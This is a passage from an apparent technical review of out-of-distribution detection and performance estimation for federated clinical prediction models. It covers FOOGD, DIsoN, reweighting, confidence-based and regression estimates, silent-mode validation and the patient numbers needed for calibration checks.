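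Liao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FOOGD*, have the participants train a second network together with the main model. It is called a score model, after a term in statistics that has nothing to do with out-of-distribution scores. For any representation *z*, it estimates the gradient of the log density,

*s*(*z*) = ∇ ln *p*(*z*),

which points in the direction in which training examples become more common. The length of this gradient, ‖*s*(*z*)‖, is the out-of-distribution score. For one variable with a normal distribution, the gradient is −(*z* − mean)/variance. If scans have a mean brightness of 40 and a standard deviation of 5, its length is 0 at a brightness of 40, 0.2 at 45 and 0.6 at 55.

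A density has to add up to 1 over all possible patients, which is very hard to enforce in a flexible network. Taking the gradient of the density's logarithm removes this requirement, because the scaling constant disappears. But nobody knows the true gradient, so the network has no obvious target to train on. *Denoising score matching* solves this problem as follows.

1. Take the representation *z* of a training example and add random noise, giving *z̃* = *z* + *σv*, where *v* is a draw from a standard normal distribution.
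2. Ask the network for the gradient at *z̃*, and compare its answer with −*v*/*σ*, which points from *z̃* back to the original.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference, and repeat with other examples and other noise.

If *z* is 2.0, *σ* is 0.5 and *v* is 1.2, the noisy value is 2.6 and the target is −2.4. Many different originals could have produced the same noisy value, so the network learns the average direction back to them. That average is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data, and when the noise is small, it is close to the gradient for the real data.

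Score matching works poorly where examples are sparse or form separate groups, so FOOGD also generates artificial representations. It starts from random points and repeatedly moves them along the estimated gradient with some added noise. It penalises the network if the results differ from the real representations, as measured by MMD.

The participants exchange the parameters of the score model and of the layers that compute the representation, and the server averages both as in ordinary federated training. No participant releases representations or summaries of them.

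FOOGD can miss an unusual scan that falls between two groups, because the gradient can be zero there. In the earlier example, one hospital's scans have a mean brightness of 40 and the other's 70. At 55, halfway between them, the pulls towards the two groups cancel out and the gradient is zero, just as it is at the centre of a group. FOOGD would therefore pass a scan at 55. It would flag a scan at 52.5, where the gradient has a length of 0.44, longer than for about 98% of ordinary scans. Exact cancellation should be rare in a representation with hundreds of numbers, but the gradient's length is still an unreliable guide to density between groups.

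The paper's mathematical analysis has a related weakness. Liao and colleagues treat the averaged network as if its output were the average of the participants' gradients. In the scanner example, that average is −(*z* − 55)/25, which makes a brightness of 55 the most typical and gives an ordinary scan from either hospital a gradient of length 0.6. Repeated rounds of averaging should bring the network closer to one trained on pooled data, so the practical result may be better, but the analysis doesn't establish this.

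### Results on everyday photographs

Liao and colleagues ran their tests on small everyday photographs rather than clinical records, dividing CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet among ten simulated participants. The unfamiliar images were house numbers, textures and photographs of places. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from one set of place photographs. "Frozen" means that the score model was added to a finished federated model without changing the federated model.

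| How the classes were split between participants | Softmax score, ordinary federated model | Score model added to the frozen model | Full FOOGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unevenly | 0.581 | 0.885 | 0.912 |
| Moderately unevenly | 0.842 | 0.958 | 0.965 |
| Nearly evenly | 0.854 | 0.970 | 0.978 |

The frozen version of FOOGD matters most for a federation that has already trained and validated a clinical model, because it gets most of the improvement without changing any predictions. The gap to full FOOGD was larger on CIFAR-100 with very uneven classes, where the frozen version had an AUROC of 0.829 and full FOOGD had 0.914.

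FOOGD's figures could be lower for shifts between hospitals, because one hospital's patients differ from another's far less than a photograph of a building differs from a photograph of a frog. On tissue slides, DIsoN's AUROC fell from 0.983 for large differences to 0.690 for mild ones.

FOOGD also targets a narrower range of shifts. It is designed to flag images of classes that no participant has, but to treat familiar objects with changed brightness or blur as ordinary. It trains the main model to give an image and an altered copy similar representations. At a hospital, it might therefore flag a new disease but ignore a new scanner. Ignoring the scanner would be welcome if the diagnostic model can handle its images, but dangerous otherwise.

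One experiment resembles using a model at an outside hospital. Three participants each held pictures in one style, such as photographs or cartoons, and Liao and colleagues tested the model on a fourth style. Average accuracy was 79.9% with FOOGD, compared with 71.5% with ordinary federated averaging. However, FOOGD's accuracy on sketches was only 41.4%. The experiment measured classification, so it is unknown whether the detector would have flagged the sketches.

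### Using DIsoN with several data holders

DIsoN assumes that one organisation holds all the training images. In a federation, every participating hospital would have to train on its own images in each round. The natural averaging rule gives the new scan a weight of 0.2, as before, and splits the remaining 0.8 among the hospitals in proportion to their data. If each round uses one plain gradient step and batch sizes follow the same proportions, this again matches central training, because the average gradient over all the images is the weighted average of the hospitals' gradients.

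DIsoN's stopping rule can cause it to label a familiar scan unfamiliar when only a small share of the training images resemble that scan. Suppose that one hospital supplied 10% of the training images and is the only participant with a certain make of scanner. An outside hospital has the same make, so its scans should count as familiar. In a batch of 16 training images and four copies of the new scan, an average of 1.6 training images come from that make. If the network cannot distinguish these from the new scan, its best estimate of the probability that any one of them is the new scan is 4/5.6, or 71%. Because this is above 0.5, the network classifies the new scan correctly and misclassifies all of the small hospital's images. It still classifies the other 90% of the training images correctly, which satisfies the 85% rule, so DIsoN can stop early and label the scan unfamiliar.

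Requiring 85% at every hospital separately would prevent this. Running DIsoN once with each hospital and keeping the highest number of rounds would also prevent it, because that number measures how similar the scan is to those from the hospital it most resembles. But this method multiplies the computation by the number of hospitals if each run takes as long as before. It also reveals which hospital's patients the new patient most resembles.

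### The cost of a live comparison

Wagner and colleagues report 40 seconds to 4 minutes per scan, and consider this practical where such a delay doesn't matter. A radiology department with 200 scans a day would need about 2 to 13 hours of computing to check them all. The check has to finish before anyone uses the prediction, so a patient with a suspected stroke could not wait 4 minutes for it.

These times probably leave out most of the network traffic. The ResNet18 used in the tests has about 11 million parameters, or roughly 45 megabytes. Sending it both ways takes 90 megabytes per round, so a scan that reaches 100 rounds needs 9 gigabytes. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, the transfers alone would take 12 minutes. Ordinary scans take the most rounds, so the most common case is also the slowest. The two sides could save time by stopping as soon as the count passes the alarm threshold,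 because further rounds can't trigger an alarm after that.

Setting the threshold also takes a lot of computation, because each held-out image needs a full run. DIsoN does have the advantage that the federation can estimate how scans from a new hospital normally score without retraining the diagnostic model. It leaves one participant out of the comparison and runs that participant's scans as if they were new. However, the layers borrowed from the diagnostic model have already been trained on that participant's images, so its scans may score as more familiar than a new hospital's would.

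Every participating hospital has to keep its training images and a computer available for as long as anyone uses the detector. If a hospital leaves or its server fails, its images drop out of the comparison. New scans that resemble them then start to look unfamiliar, which makes the old threshold wrong. A detector like FOOGD avoids these problems because the outside hospital runs a trained network on its own machine.

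### What the exchanged parameters reveal

DIsoN most exposes the new patient, who never contributed to the model, because the outside hospital's update comes from that patient's scan alone. An update in ordinary federated training mixes information from many patients. If the hospital takes one plain gradient step, anyone who knows the step size *η* can recover the scan's exact gradient by subtracting *θ_T* from *θ* and dividing by *η*. Attackers can use such gradients to reconstruct the original image, which is called gradient inversion. Taking more local steps makes this harder, but the data holder receives another update from the same scan in every round.

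Information also leaks from the data holder to the outside hospital. The outside hospital knows its own parameters and receives the average, so it can compute the data holder's parameters as (*θ_new* − 0.2*θ_T*)/0.8. It could also submit invented scans and learn from the round counts what kinds of image the training set contains. Limiting the number of queries would slow this down.

Differential privacy can protect the training images, because each is one of thousands and a modest amount of noise can hide it. It cannot usefully protect the new scan, because the outside hospital's update would have to look nearly the same whatever the scan showed, and DIsoN needs the update to depend on the scan. Secure aggregation, in which the parties learn only the combined update, is more promising. Like pooling reference statistics, it needs at least three parties, so the outside hospital must be joined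 by two or more data holders.

FOOGD exposes no new patients, because the outside hospital sends nothing. Liao and colleagues consider the participants' exposure comparable to that in existing federated methods. They argue that reconstructing the original data from the score model would be extremely hard, and they leave differential privacy to future work. However, a score model can also generate data, as its training procedure shows, so an outside hospital could use it to produce representations that resemble those of training patients. If the model has memorised rare patients, some of those representations may be close to real ones.

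*Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2024) reports that federations without a central server can leak less than those with one when they train deep neural networks, but leak about as much when they train simpler models such as logistic regression. The result depends on a particular way of coordinating the members, which neither DIsoN nor FOOGD uses.

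### From images to laboratory values

DIsoN depends heavily on random alterations that preserve an image's meaning, such as rotating a photograph of a mole by 15 degrees. Without these alterations, its FPR95 on skin photographs was 31 percentage points higher. Laboratory values are harder to alter in this way, because a creatinine raised by 15% may indicate a sicker patient. Small random changes within each test's measurement error might work, but they would be much weaker than rotating or cropping an image, and the network might still memorise each patient.

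FOOGD's score model transfers more easily because it uses representations, which are continuous even when the patient's record contains categories such as admission type. Like other scores based on representations, it misses changes in information that the main network discards. For a short list of laboratory values, a federation could try a simpler density model. Liao and colleagues describe an earlier method, FedGMM, in which participants jointly fit a mixture of normal distributions and flag examples with low probability. They consider such mixtures too crude for image data, but a mixture could represent two groups of patients without treating values between the groups as typical.

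Missing tests would be a problem for DIsoN even with a good substitute for image alterations. If the outside hospital never measures lactate and the training hospitals nearly always do, the network can separate each new patient from the training patients by the missing value alone. Every new patient would then trigger an alarm, including those whose predictions barely depend on lactate.

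## Estimating the model's performance at the new hospital

No method can reliably estimate a model's performance at a new hospital from its patients' measurements alone, because patients at two hospitals can have identical measurements but opposite risks. Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals test positive, and the model predicts a risk of 80% for them and 20% for everyone else.

| Hospital | Actual risk after a positive test | Actual risk after a negative test | Model's AUROC |
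|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| B | 20% | 80% | 0.20 |

The measurements and predictions look the same at both hospitals, so any estimate that uses only these will give the same AUROC for both. That AUROC will be wrong by at least 0.30 at one of the two hospitals. Real concept shifts are rarely this extreme, but milder ones are just as impossible to detect from measurements and predictions alone.

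Anyone who estimates performance without outcomes therefore has to assume something in their place. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most methods assume pure covariate shift, so that patients with the same measurements have the same risk everywhere. The three approaches below make this assumption in different forms:

- Reweighting assumes that training patients who resemble the new hospital's patients also have similar outcomes.
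- Confidence-based estimation assumes that a predicted probability is as trustworthy at the new hospital as it was in the federation.
- Regression across hospitals assumes that the new hospital follows the same pattern as earlier ones.

An estimate of the model's AUROC at the new hospital should also be more accurate than guessing its average AUROC across hospitals. According to Statistics Views' *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, the AUROC of a clinical model typically varies by about 0.05 between settings, so a model that averages 0.7 can have an AUROC anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. If 0.05 is the standard deviation of a normal distribution, guessing the average for every hospital would give a mean absolute error of about 0.04.

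### Reweighting the training patients

Suppose that 40% of the federation's patients are over 70, compared with 60% at the outside hospital. The federation can give each patient over 70 a weight of 1.5 and each younger patient a weight of 0.67, so that patients over 70 make up 60% of the total weight. It can then estimate the model's error at the outside hospital by taking the weighted average of the errors on its own patients. If the average squared error is 0.12 for patients over 70 and 0.06 for the others, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.06, or 0.096, compared with 0.084 in the federation.

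The standard version of this method, importance weighting, uses the ratio of the two hospitals' densities as the weight, which usually takes patient-level data from both. El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, need only averages from the new hospital. Let *μ* be the list of published averages, and let *z_i* be the corresponding values for training patient *i*, such as age and a 1 or 0 for diabetes. The weights *w_i* must satisfy

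Σ *w_i z_i* = *μ*, Σ *w_i* = 1, and *w_i* ≥ 0.

With thousands of patients and a few dozen averages, infinitely many sets of weights usually satisfy these conditions. El-Hay and Yanover choose the set with the highest entropy, −Σ *w_i* ln *w_i*, which keeps the weights as equal as possible. Setting the derivative to zero, with a list of multipliers *ν* for the averages, gives

*w_i* ∝ exp(*ν* · *z_i*).

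The computer therefore only has to find *ν*, which contains one number per published average, rather than a separate weight for every patient.

The federation then applies the weights to the usual performance measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk *p_i* and the outcome *y_i* (1 or 0), and its weighted version is Σ *w_i*(*p_i* − *y_i*)². The weighted AUROC weights each pair of patients, one with the outcome and one without, by the product of their weights. The federation should calculate these measures on patients it held out from training.

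### Averages with and without outcomes

The choice of averages determines whether an outside hospital can use the method without outcome data. El-Hay and Yanover's main example uses separate averages for patients with and without the outcome, plus the outcome's overall frequency. Medical papers often publish these figures in their first table, but a hospital can't calculate them before it knows its patients' outcomes.

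Averages split by outcome can even reveal concept shift. In the example of hospitals A and B, 80% of the patients with the outcome at A had a positive test, compared with 20% at B. Weighting A's patients to match B's figures gives the correct AUROC of 0.20. Without the split, the only average is the share of positive tests, which is 50% at both hospitals, so all the weights stay equal and the estimate for B is 0.80.

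A hospital that has outcomes and can run the model doesn't need reweighting, because it can calculate the AUROC directly. The split version is more useful to a model's supplier, who may have a hospital's published statistics but no access to its records. An outside hospital that is still waiting for outcomes can use only the version without the split, and the accuracy figures below may be too optimistic for it.

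### How accurate reweighting has been

El-Hay and Yanover first tested the method on simulated patients with ten variables. They used the averages and variances of each variable, split by outcome, and changed how the variables went together. The table gives averages over 200 simulations with 5,000 patients. The last column is a rough measure of how many equally weighted patients would carry as much information as the weighted ones. (It is 5,000 × exp(−*D*), where *D* is the reported divergence of the weights from equal weights.)

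| Change in correlations | AUROC on original population | Actual AUROC on new population | Average error of estimate | Effective number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.841 | 0.726 | 0.011 | 3,300 |
| Medium | 0.850 | 0.735 | 0.019 | 1,300 |
| Strong | 0.847 | 0.733 | 0.043 | 90 |

The estimates were always much better than assuming the original AUROC would carry over, which would have been wrong by more than 0.11. But when the correlations changed a lot, their average error was about the same as that of the guess described above. The published averages don't describe correlations within each outcome group, and the effective number of patients fell below 100. A federation should report the effective number of patients with the estimate, since 5,000 training patients may provide no more information than the patients of a small clinic.

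El-Hay and Yanover also used British primary-care records to test three existing scores for the risk of stroke in women with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They reweighted the British patients to match the published characteristics of other databases. For one score, ATRIA, the estimate's 95% interval overlapped the actual AUROC in three of six databases. In two others, the interval did not overlap the actual AUROC, but the estimate was closer to it than the British AUROC was. The outcome was defined slightly differently in the British data, where the researchers counted deaths as well as strokes because primary-care records often miss strokes in patients who died. Reweighting cannot correct for this difference in definition.

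El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2023) ran a larger test in *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*, using five American databases covering more than 8 million patients. They trained models on each database to predict five problems, including seizures and fractures, in the year after a diagnosis of major depression. They then estimated each model's performance on the other databases. Some models used only age and sex, while others added 84 items of medical history.

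For most of the larger models, the estimated AUROC was closer to the actual AUROC than the original database's AUROC was. For the models that used only age and sex, the estimate was sometimes further away. Matching age and sex still allows the patients to differ in every other way, so a hospital may want to publish averages for more variables than the model uses.

Estimates of the Brier score were very accurate for both types of model, but this is less impressive because seizures were rare. They affected 0.38% of patients in a database of employees and their families, and 0.86% in one of retirees. A model that gave every patient the average risk *p* would have a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), or about 0.0038 and 0.0085. Models of rare events usually improve on this only slightly, so the outcome's frequency nearly determines the score. If the published statistics include that frequency, the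 estimate is almost certain to be accurate.

### When no weights fit

Reweighting can't add kinds of patients that the training data lack. In the American test, 12.4% of patients in the employee database were under 20, compared with 0.0% in the retiree database, so no weights can make the retirees resemble the employees and their families. Reweighting the employee database to resemble the retirees is possible but fragile. Only 0.7% of its patients were 65 or older, compared with 97.2% of the retirees, so each older patient would need about 139 times the usual weight.

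If no weights match all the averages exactly, El-Hay and Yanover look for the closest match. They minimise

‖Σ *w_i z_i* − *μ*‖ + *λD*,

where *D* again measures how unequal the weights are and *λ* is a very small number. This always produces weights, and therefore always produces an estimate, however poor the match. The later American test added a safeguard. El-Hay and colleagues compared each variable's weighted average with its published one, divided the difference by the standard deviation, and gave no estimate if the result exceeded 0.1 for any variable. For a condition that affects about half of patients, this limit allows a mismatch of about five percentage points.

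Failure to produce an estimate is also useful information. In some cases where the age-and-sex estimate was worse than the original AUROC, the larger model gave no estimate, which suggests that the databases differed in medical history in ways that age and sex did not reveal. But a successful match doesn't guarantee that the training data contain similar patients. For example, the hospitals described earlier would match perfectly on the separate averages, even though patients over 70 had good kidney function at one and poor kidney function at the other.

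Data errors can also cause reweighting to match the new hospital's patients to the wrong training patients. If a conversion mistake makes every creatinine 59% too high, reweighting will favour training patients whose creatinine really was that high. The result estimates performance for patients with kidney disease, not for healthier patients with wrongly converted results. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* is about such cases, in which the population changes and data-quality problems occur together.

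### Reweighting inside a federation

The outside hospital could publish its averages, and each hospital in the federation could reweight its own held-out patients to match them. Each would then return the model's estimated AUROC and Brier score, the effective number of patients after reweighting, and the largest remaining mismatch in the averages. No hospital would share patient records.

Separate estimates also show how much results differ between participants. Suppose three hospitals match the same averages well and return AUROCs of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.68. If the effective sample sizes are small, chance could explain some of the spread. If they are large, the third hospital's patients must differ in some way the averages don't capture, or must have different risks from patients elsewhere with the same measurements. The new hospital could resemble any of the three, so its estimate should cover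 the whole range of AUROCs, not just their mean.

The participants could also calculate one set of weights across all their patients combined. A server sends out a trial value of *ν*, and each hospital returns the sums of exp(*ν* · *z_i*) and *z_i* × exp(*ν* · *z_i*) over its own patients. The server divides the total of the second sum by the total of the first to get the weighted averages, then adjusts *ν* until they match *μ*. The Brier score needs only another simple sum, while the AUROC needs weighted histograms of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome.

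The pooled version works even when no single hospital has enough patients of every kind, but it hides the variation between hospitals. It can also reveal information about individual patients, because the sums mostly describe a few patients if those patients have very large weights. Secure aggregation reduces this risk. El-Hay and Yanover leave the link with federated learning to future work, so a federation should first test the procedure by treating each participant in turn as the outside hospital.

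### Using the model's own confidence

Confidence-based estimation needs no averages from the federation once the method is set up. The model's confidence in a classification is its maximum softmax probability, the largest it gives to any outcome. In a calibrated model, this equals the chance that the classification is right, so the average confidence over all of the new hospital's patients is an estimate of the model's accuracy:

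estimated accuracy = (1/*M*) Σ *q_i*,

where *M* is the number of patients and *q_i* is the model's confidence for patient *i*.

Neural networks are often overconfident, so the federation first corrects the confidence on held-out patients with known outcomes. *Temperature scaling* divides the logits by a number *T*, chosen so that average confidence equals actual accuracy. *Average thresholded confidence*, a method by Garg and others, uses a cut-off instead. If the model is right for 880 of 1,000 held-out patients, the method sets the cut-off so that 880 of them have a confidence above it. Suppose this cut-off is 0.71. If 820 of 1,000 patients at the new hospital have a confidence above 0.71, the estimated accuracy there is 82%. The method assumes only that the number of patients above the cut-off still equals the number the model classifies correctly, not that they are the same patients.

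Accuracy is a poor measure for rare outcomes, since a model that never predicts kidney injury is 98% accurate where 2% of patients develop it. The earlier kidney-injury model, which flags 80% of patients who will develop the injury and 10% of the others, also shows how misleading an accurate estimate of accuracy can be. In the federation, where 15% of patients develop the injury, 59% of flagged patients and 4% of unflagged ones do. An outside hospital with a prevalence of 2% would get these results if it assumed that the federation's figures still applied:

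| | Estimated without outcomes | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 90% |
| Flagged patients who develop the injury | 59% | 14% |
| All patients who develop the injury | 10% | 2% |

The estimated accuracy is off by only two percentage points. But a doctor who expected more than half of the alerts to be correct would find that six out of seven were false.

### Correcting each class separately

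*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem that arises when few patients in the training data have the outcome. A model trained on such data tends to misclassify sick patients as healthy but rarely misclassifies healthy patients as sick. It is therefore overconfident when it classifies a patient as healthy and underconfident when it classifies a patient as sick. Applying the same confidence correction to all patients can make the underconfidence worse.

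In the following invented example, 900 of 1,000 held-out patients receive a classification of healthy and 100 a classification of sick.

| Classification | Average confidence | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy (900 patients) | 97% | 93% |
| Sick (100 patients) | 60% | 80% |
| All | 93.3% | 91.7% |

A single correction might lower the model's confidence for every patient by 1.6 points to match the overall accuracy. Now suppose the model classifies 30% of patients at the new hospital as sick, and its accuracy within each class stays the same. Its overall accuracy there is 0.7 × 93% + 0.3 × 80%, or 89%. The single correction gives an estimate of 84%, which is further off than the 86% estimated without any correction. Separate corrections for the two classes give the correct 89%.

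Li and colleagues' tool, MOVAL, makes such class-specific corrections and combines several measures of confidence. It can also estimate sensitivity, precision and AUROC. Li and colleagues tested it on six tasks with natural and medical images, in 6,572 settings. They report 43% less estimation error than existing methods on real-world classification and over 50% less on segmentation, where a model outlines structures such as brain lesions. These are relative improvements, so a hospital cannot tell from them how far off an estimate could be.

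Li and colleagues mainly consider acquisition shifts, such as images from a different scanner. MOVAL sets its corrections using the federation's outcomes, so it cannot detect when the same confidence corresponds to a different risk at the new hospital. Class-specific corrections help when the balance between predicted classes changes, but they do not solve the kidney-injury problem above, where accuracy within the flagged group fell from 59% to 14%.

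### Which changes on chest X-rays signal harm

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested whether changes in unlabelled chest X-rays could predict a fall in performance. They altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, and measured how each alteration changed the Brier scores of two public neural networks. They also measured how far the images' representations and the networks' outputs moved.

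An experiment by Badea and colleagues shows that an alarm does not necessarily mean that a model performs worse. Each network represents an image by 1,024 numbers and computes a logit for each disease as a weighted sum of them. If a logit were the sum of two numbers, adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second would change the representation but not the logit. With the five diseases in the study, the representation can move in 1,019 independent directions out of 1,024 without changing any logit. The experiment moved the representations in such directions, at three strengths in both networks. The predictions stayed the same, but a test on the representations raised an alarm all six times, while a test on the five logits raised none.

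Results were similar for the altered images. The test on representations raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations, compared with 52% for the test on logits. Badea and colleagues predicted the change in Brier score with a simple regression, which they fitted on some types of alteration in one network and tested on another type in the other network. The shift in the average predicted probabilities was the most accurate predictor, with a mean error of 0.0068. Neither measure based on representations did significantly better than always predicting the average change from the training examples.

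But the best signal depended on the kind of harm. MMD on the representations was the best signal of a fall in AUROC. This makes sense because shifting every patient's logit equally changes the average probability but not the ranking of patients. A hospital that monitors only the model's average output could therefore miss a loss of ranking ability.

These results apply to artificial changes to images of the same patients, so neither the prevalence nor the patients' true risks changed. Neither network met the study's preset standard of an average AUROC of 0.75 on the unaltered images. Badea and colleagues kept both networks but limited their claims to what the signals measure. They warn that an estimate made without outcomes fails whenever either the signal or the errors change without the other.

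### Predicting AUROC at the Italian diabetes centres

The Italian study of diabetic retinopathy tested whether a regression fitted to some outside centres could predict the model's performance at others. A warning before use would have been valuable at the outside centres, because the model performed much worse at many of them. Its AUROC, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged 75.3 at the five participating centres but 58.2 at 13 of the 15 outside ones, where it ranged from 22.2 to 76.1.

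Cacciatore and colleagues multiply several properties of an outside centre to get a single number,

*X* = (*η*/*n*) × *D*_miss × *D*_75 × *D*_auto × *p̄*.

Here *η* is the number of healthy patients divided by the number with retinopathy, and *n* is the total number of patients. The three distances are the ones described earlier, based on missing data, 75th percentiles and the autoencoder. The last factor, *p̄*, is the average predicted risk. The predicted AUROC is *mX* + *q*, where *m* and *q* come from a linear regression on the 13 outside centres. The regression explained 76.7% of the variation in AUROC and had an average error of 6.1 points.

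A new hospital without outcome data might replace *η* with a figure from a disease registry, but the study didn't test this. The regression also requires outcome data from many outside centres, which most federations don't have.

A more basic problem is that *η*/*n* mostly reflects how few sick patients the centre has. It equals the share of healthy patients divided by the number of sick ones. A centre with 90 healthy patients and 10 sick ones has an *η* of 9, so *η*/*n* is 0.09. If the centre collects twice as many patients of the same kind, *η*/*n* falls to 0.045 and the predicted AUROC changes, although the model works just as well for those patients as before. Having few sick patients makes the measured AUROC less certain but does not by itself make the model worse.

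The explained variation of 76.7% also depends on two centres with AUROCs of 22.2 and 33.3. These equal 2/9 and 1/3 as percentages, which suggests that the centres had only a few sick or healthy patients to compare, so chance may explain much of the result. Recalculating from the published results for the other 11 centres gives an explained variation of only 20%, with a p-value of about 0.17. Cacciatore and colleagues had decided to discard any regression that explained less than 60% or had a p-value above 0.05, so the 11-centre regression would have failed both criteria. The average error for the 11 centres was 6.6 points, compared with 7.9 for guessing their average AUROC each time.

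Only two centres tested the regression on data not used to fit it. The errors were small, at 3.6 and 2.6 points, but the centre with the 2.6-point error had only 25 patients. Even with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the standard error of its AUROC would be about 12 points, so a prediction within 2.6 points of that AUROC is weak evidence that the regression is accurate.

### The suitability score

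Cacciatore and colleagues convert the predicted AUROC into a suitability score. It equals the percentage of variation explained by the regression, multiplied by

(100 − |predicted AUROC − 75.27|)/100,

where 75.27 is the average AUROC at the participating centres. They consider the model safe to use at a centre that scores 50 or more.

| Outside centre | Actual AUROC | Predicted AUROC | Suitability score |
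|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 76.1 | 68.5 | 71.5 |
| 6 | 51.1 | 68.3 | 71.4 |
| 10 | 48.7 | 54.3 | 60.6 |
| 19 | 33.3 | 30.6 | 42.5 |
| 13 | 22.2 | 26.4 | 39.2 |

The threshold of 50 is far too low. Since the regression explained 76.7% of the variation, a centre passes if its predicted AUROC is within 34.8 points of 75.27, so a predicted AUROC of 40.5 is enough. A model that ranked patients at random would have an AUROC of 50 and would pass with a score of 57. At centre 10, the model actually performed slightly worse than chance, but the centre passed easily.

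A stricter threshold would have flagged centre 10 but not centre 6. Centres 5 to 8 all had predicted AUROCs between 68.3 and 68.7, while their actual AUROCs ranged from 51.1 to 76.1. Cacciatore and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't explain these differences. Concept shift could be a cause, as could differences between patients that the 75th percentiles and other summaries did not capture. Without outcomes, centre 6 could not have discovered that the model was nearly useless for its patients.

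### Checking predictions in silent mode

A hospital can measure the model's performance, rather than rely on assumptions, by running it in silent mode. The software stores predictions for live patients without showing them to clinicians, and the hospital compares them with the outcomes once those are known. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) discusses the "validation gap", the difference between the setting where researchers test a model and the one where clinicians will use it. Silent mode makes this gap small because it uses the hospital's own patients, equipment and software.

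Hiding the predictions also keeps them from changing the outcomes. If doctors see a high predicted risk of kidney injury and stop a harmful drug in time, the patient stays well and a correct prediction looks like a false alarm. Alpers and Westphal list treatment decisions after a prediction among the events that can distort a validation. However, even a successful silent run doesn't show how well the model will work once doctors act on its predictions.

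When outcomes take a long time to occur, testing the model on old records is a faster alternative. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) warn in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that the records must reflect the moment when the hospital will use the model. If the hospital will use it before surgery, for example, the test must leave out measurements taken during or after the operation. Silent mode leaves these out automatically and also exposes problems such as laboratory results that arrive too late for the prediction.

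Riley and colleagues recommend applying the model exactly as its developers specified it, then checking its calibration, its ranking of patients and its clinical usefulness. The simplest calibration check is the ratio of observed to expected cases. If the patients' predicted risks add up to 50 but 60 patients have the outcome, the ratio is 1.2, and the model underestimates the average risk.

A model can have a ratio close to 1 and still make serious errors. Riley and colleagues tested one such model, which predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, on 38,642 patients. The ratio was 1.01 and the AUROC was 0.81, but the model overestimated risk for patients whose predicted risk was above about 20%. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend plotting a smooth curve of observed against predicted risk over the whole range. Their other example, a model for breast cancer recurrence, had a ratio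 of 1.27, so recurrences were 27% more common than predicted.

### How many patients the check needs

The number of patients depends on how precisely the hospital wants to know the observed-to-expected ratio. If each of *n* patients has the outcome with probability *p*, the expected number of cases is *np*, with a variance of about *np*(1 − *p*). The variance of the logarithm of the number of cases is roughly this divided by (*np*)², or (1 − *p*)/(*np*). Treating the total of the predicted risks as fixed, the required number of patients is therefore

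*n* = (1 − *p*)/(*p* × SE²),

where SE is the desired standard error of the logarithm of the ratio. A standard error of 0.1 gives a 95% interval of 0.82 to 1.22 if the observed ratio is 1. With a standard error of 0.2, the interval is 0.68 to 1.48.

| Outcome frequency | Patients needed for SE = 0.1 | Expected cases | Patients needed for SE = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4,900 | 98 | 1,225 |
| 5% | 1,900 | 95 | 475 |
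| 15% | 567 | 85 | 142 |
| 30% | 234 | 70 | 59 |

The number of patients needed for a standard error of 0.1 varies widely, but the number of cases is always somewhat below 100. A hospital that doesn't know its outcome frequency in advance can therefore plan to collect data until it has recorded about 100 cases. With 200 operations a month, this takes about ten months if the outcome frequency is 5% and about two years if it is 2%. Waiting for the last patients' outcomes adds a month for 30-day mortality and a year for one-year mortality.

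A hospital can detect serious miscalibration within weeks, even though it needs many months to confirm that a model is well calibrated. In the kidney-injury example, the predictions implied that 10% of the outside hospital's patients would develop the injury, but only 2% did. Among the first 200 patients, the hospital would expect 20 cases and see about 4. If the predictions were right, the chance of so few cases would be about 1 in 100,000.

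About 100 cases are too few to estimate precisely how well the model ranks patients by risk. With 95 cases among 1,900 patients, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.81. Measuring calibration across the range of risks, or separately for groups such as women or older patients, takes more cases than measuring the overall ratio.

The silent run can also test the methods that estimate performance without outcomes. Before the outcomes arrive, the hospital can record the performance that reweighting and confidence-based estimation predict, then compare it with the actual performance. One hospital gives only one comparison, but a federation that collects them from every outside hospital would gradually learn how large the methods' errors usually are.

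## Adjusting or fine-tuning the model on local data

A hospital that has collected outcomes, for example during a silent run, can adjust the model to its own patients instead of using it unchanged or rejecting it. The table lists the options in order of how much local data they need.

| Option | What the hospital estimates | What it can repair | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New decision threshold | One cut-off | Too many or too few flags | Wrong predicted risks, poor ranking |
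| Corrected intercept | One number | Prevalence shift | Risks that are too extreme or too cautious, poor ranking |
| Intercept and slope | Two numbers | Prevalence shift, and risks that are too extreme or too cautious | Different true risks among patients with the same predicted risk |
| Fine-tuning the last layers | Often a hundred numbers or more | Some concept shift | Anything that the earlier layers discard |
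| Fine-tuning everything | Often millions of numbers | Most shifts, including new equipment | Errors from having few local cases |
| A purely local model | All parameters, from scratch | Any shift, in principle | Kinds of patient that are rare locally |

The hospital should fix data errors before it adjusts or fine-tunes the model. If a conversion mistake makes every creatinine value too high, a kidney-injury model will overestimate risk. Lowering the model's intercept will bring the average predicted risk back to normal, but it will also hide the mistake, and the model will underestimate risk once somebody corrects the data. The hospital also has to test the adjusted model on patients it didn't use for the adjustment, and regulators may limit what the hospital can change.

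### A new threshold

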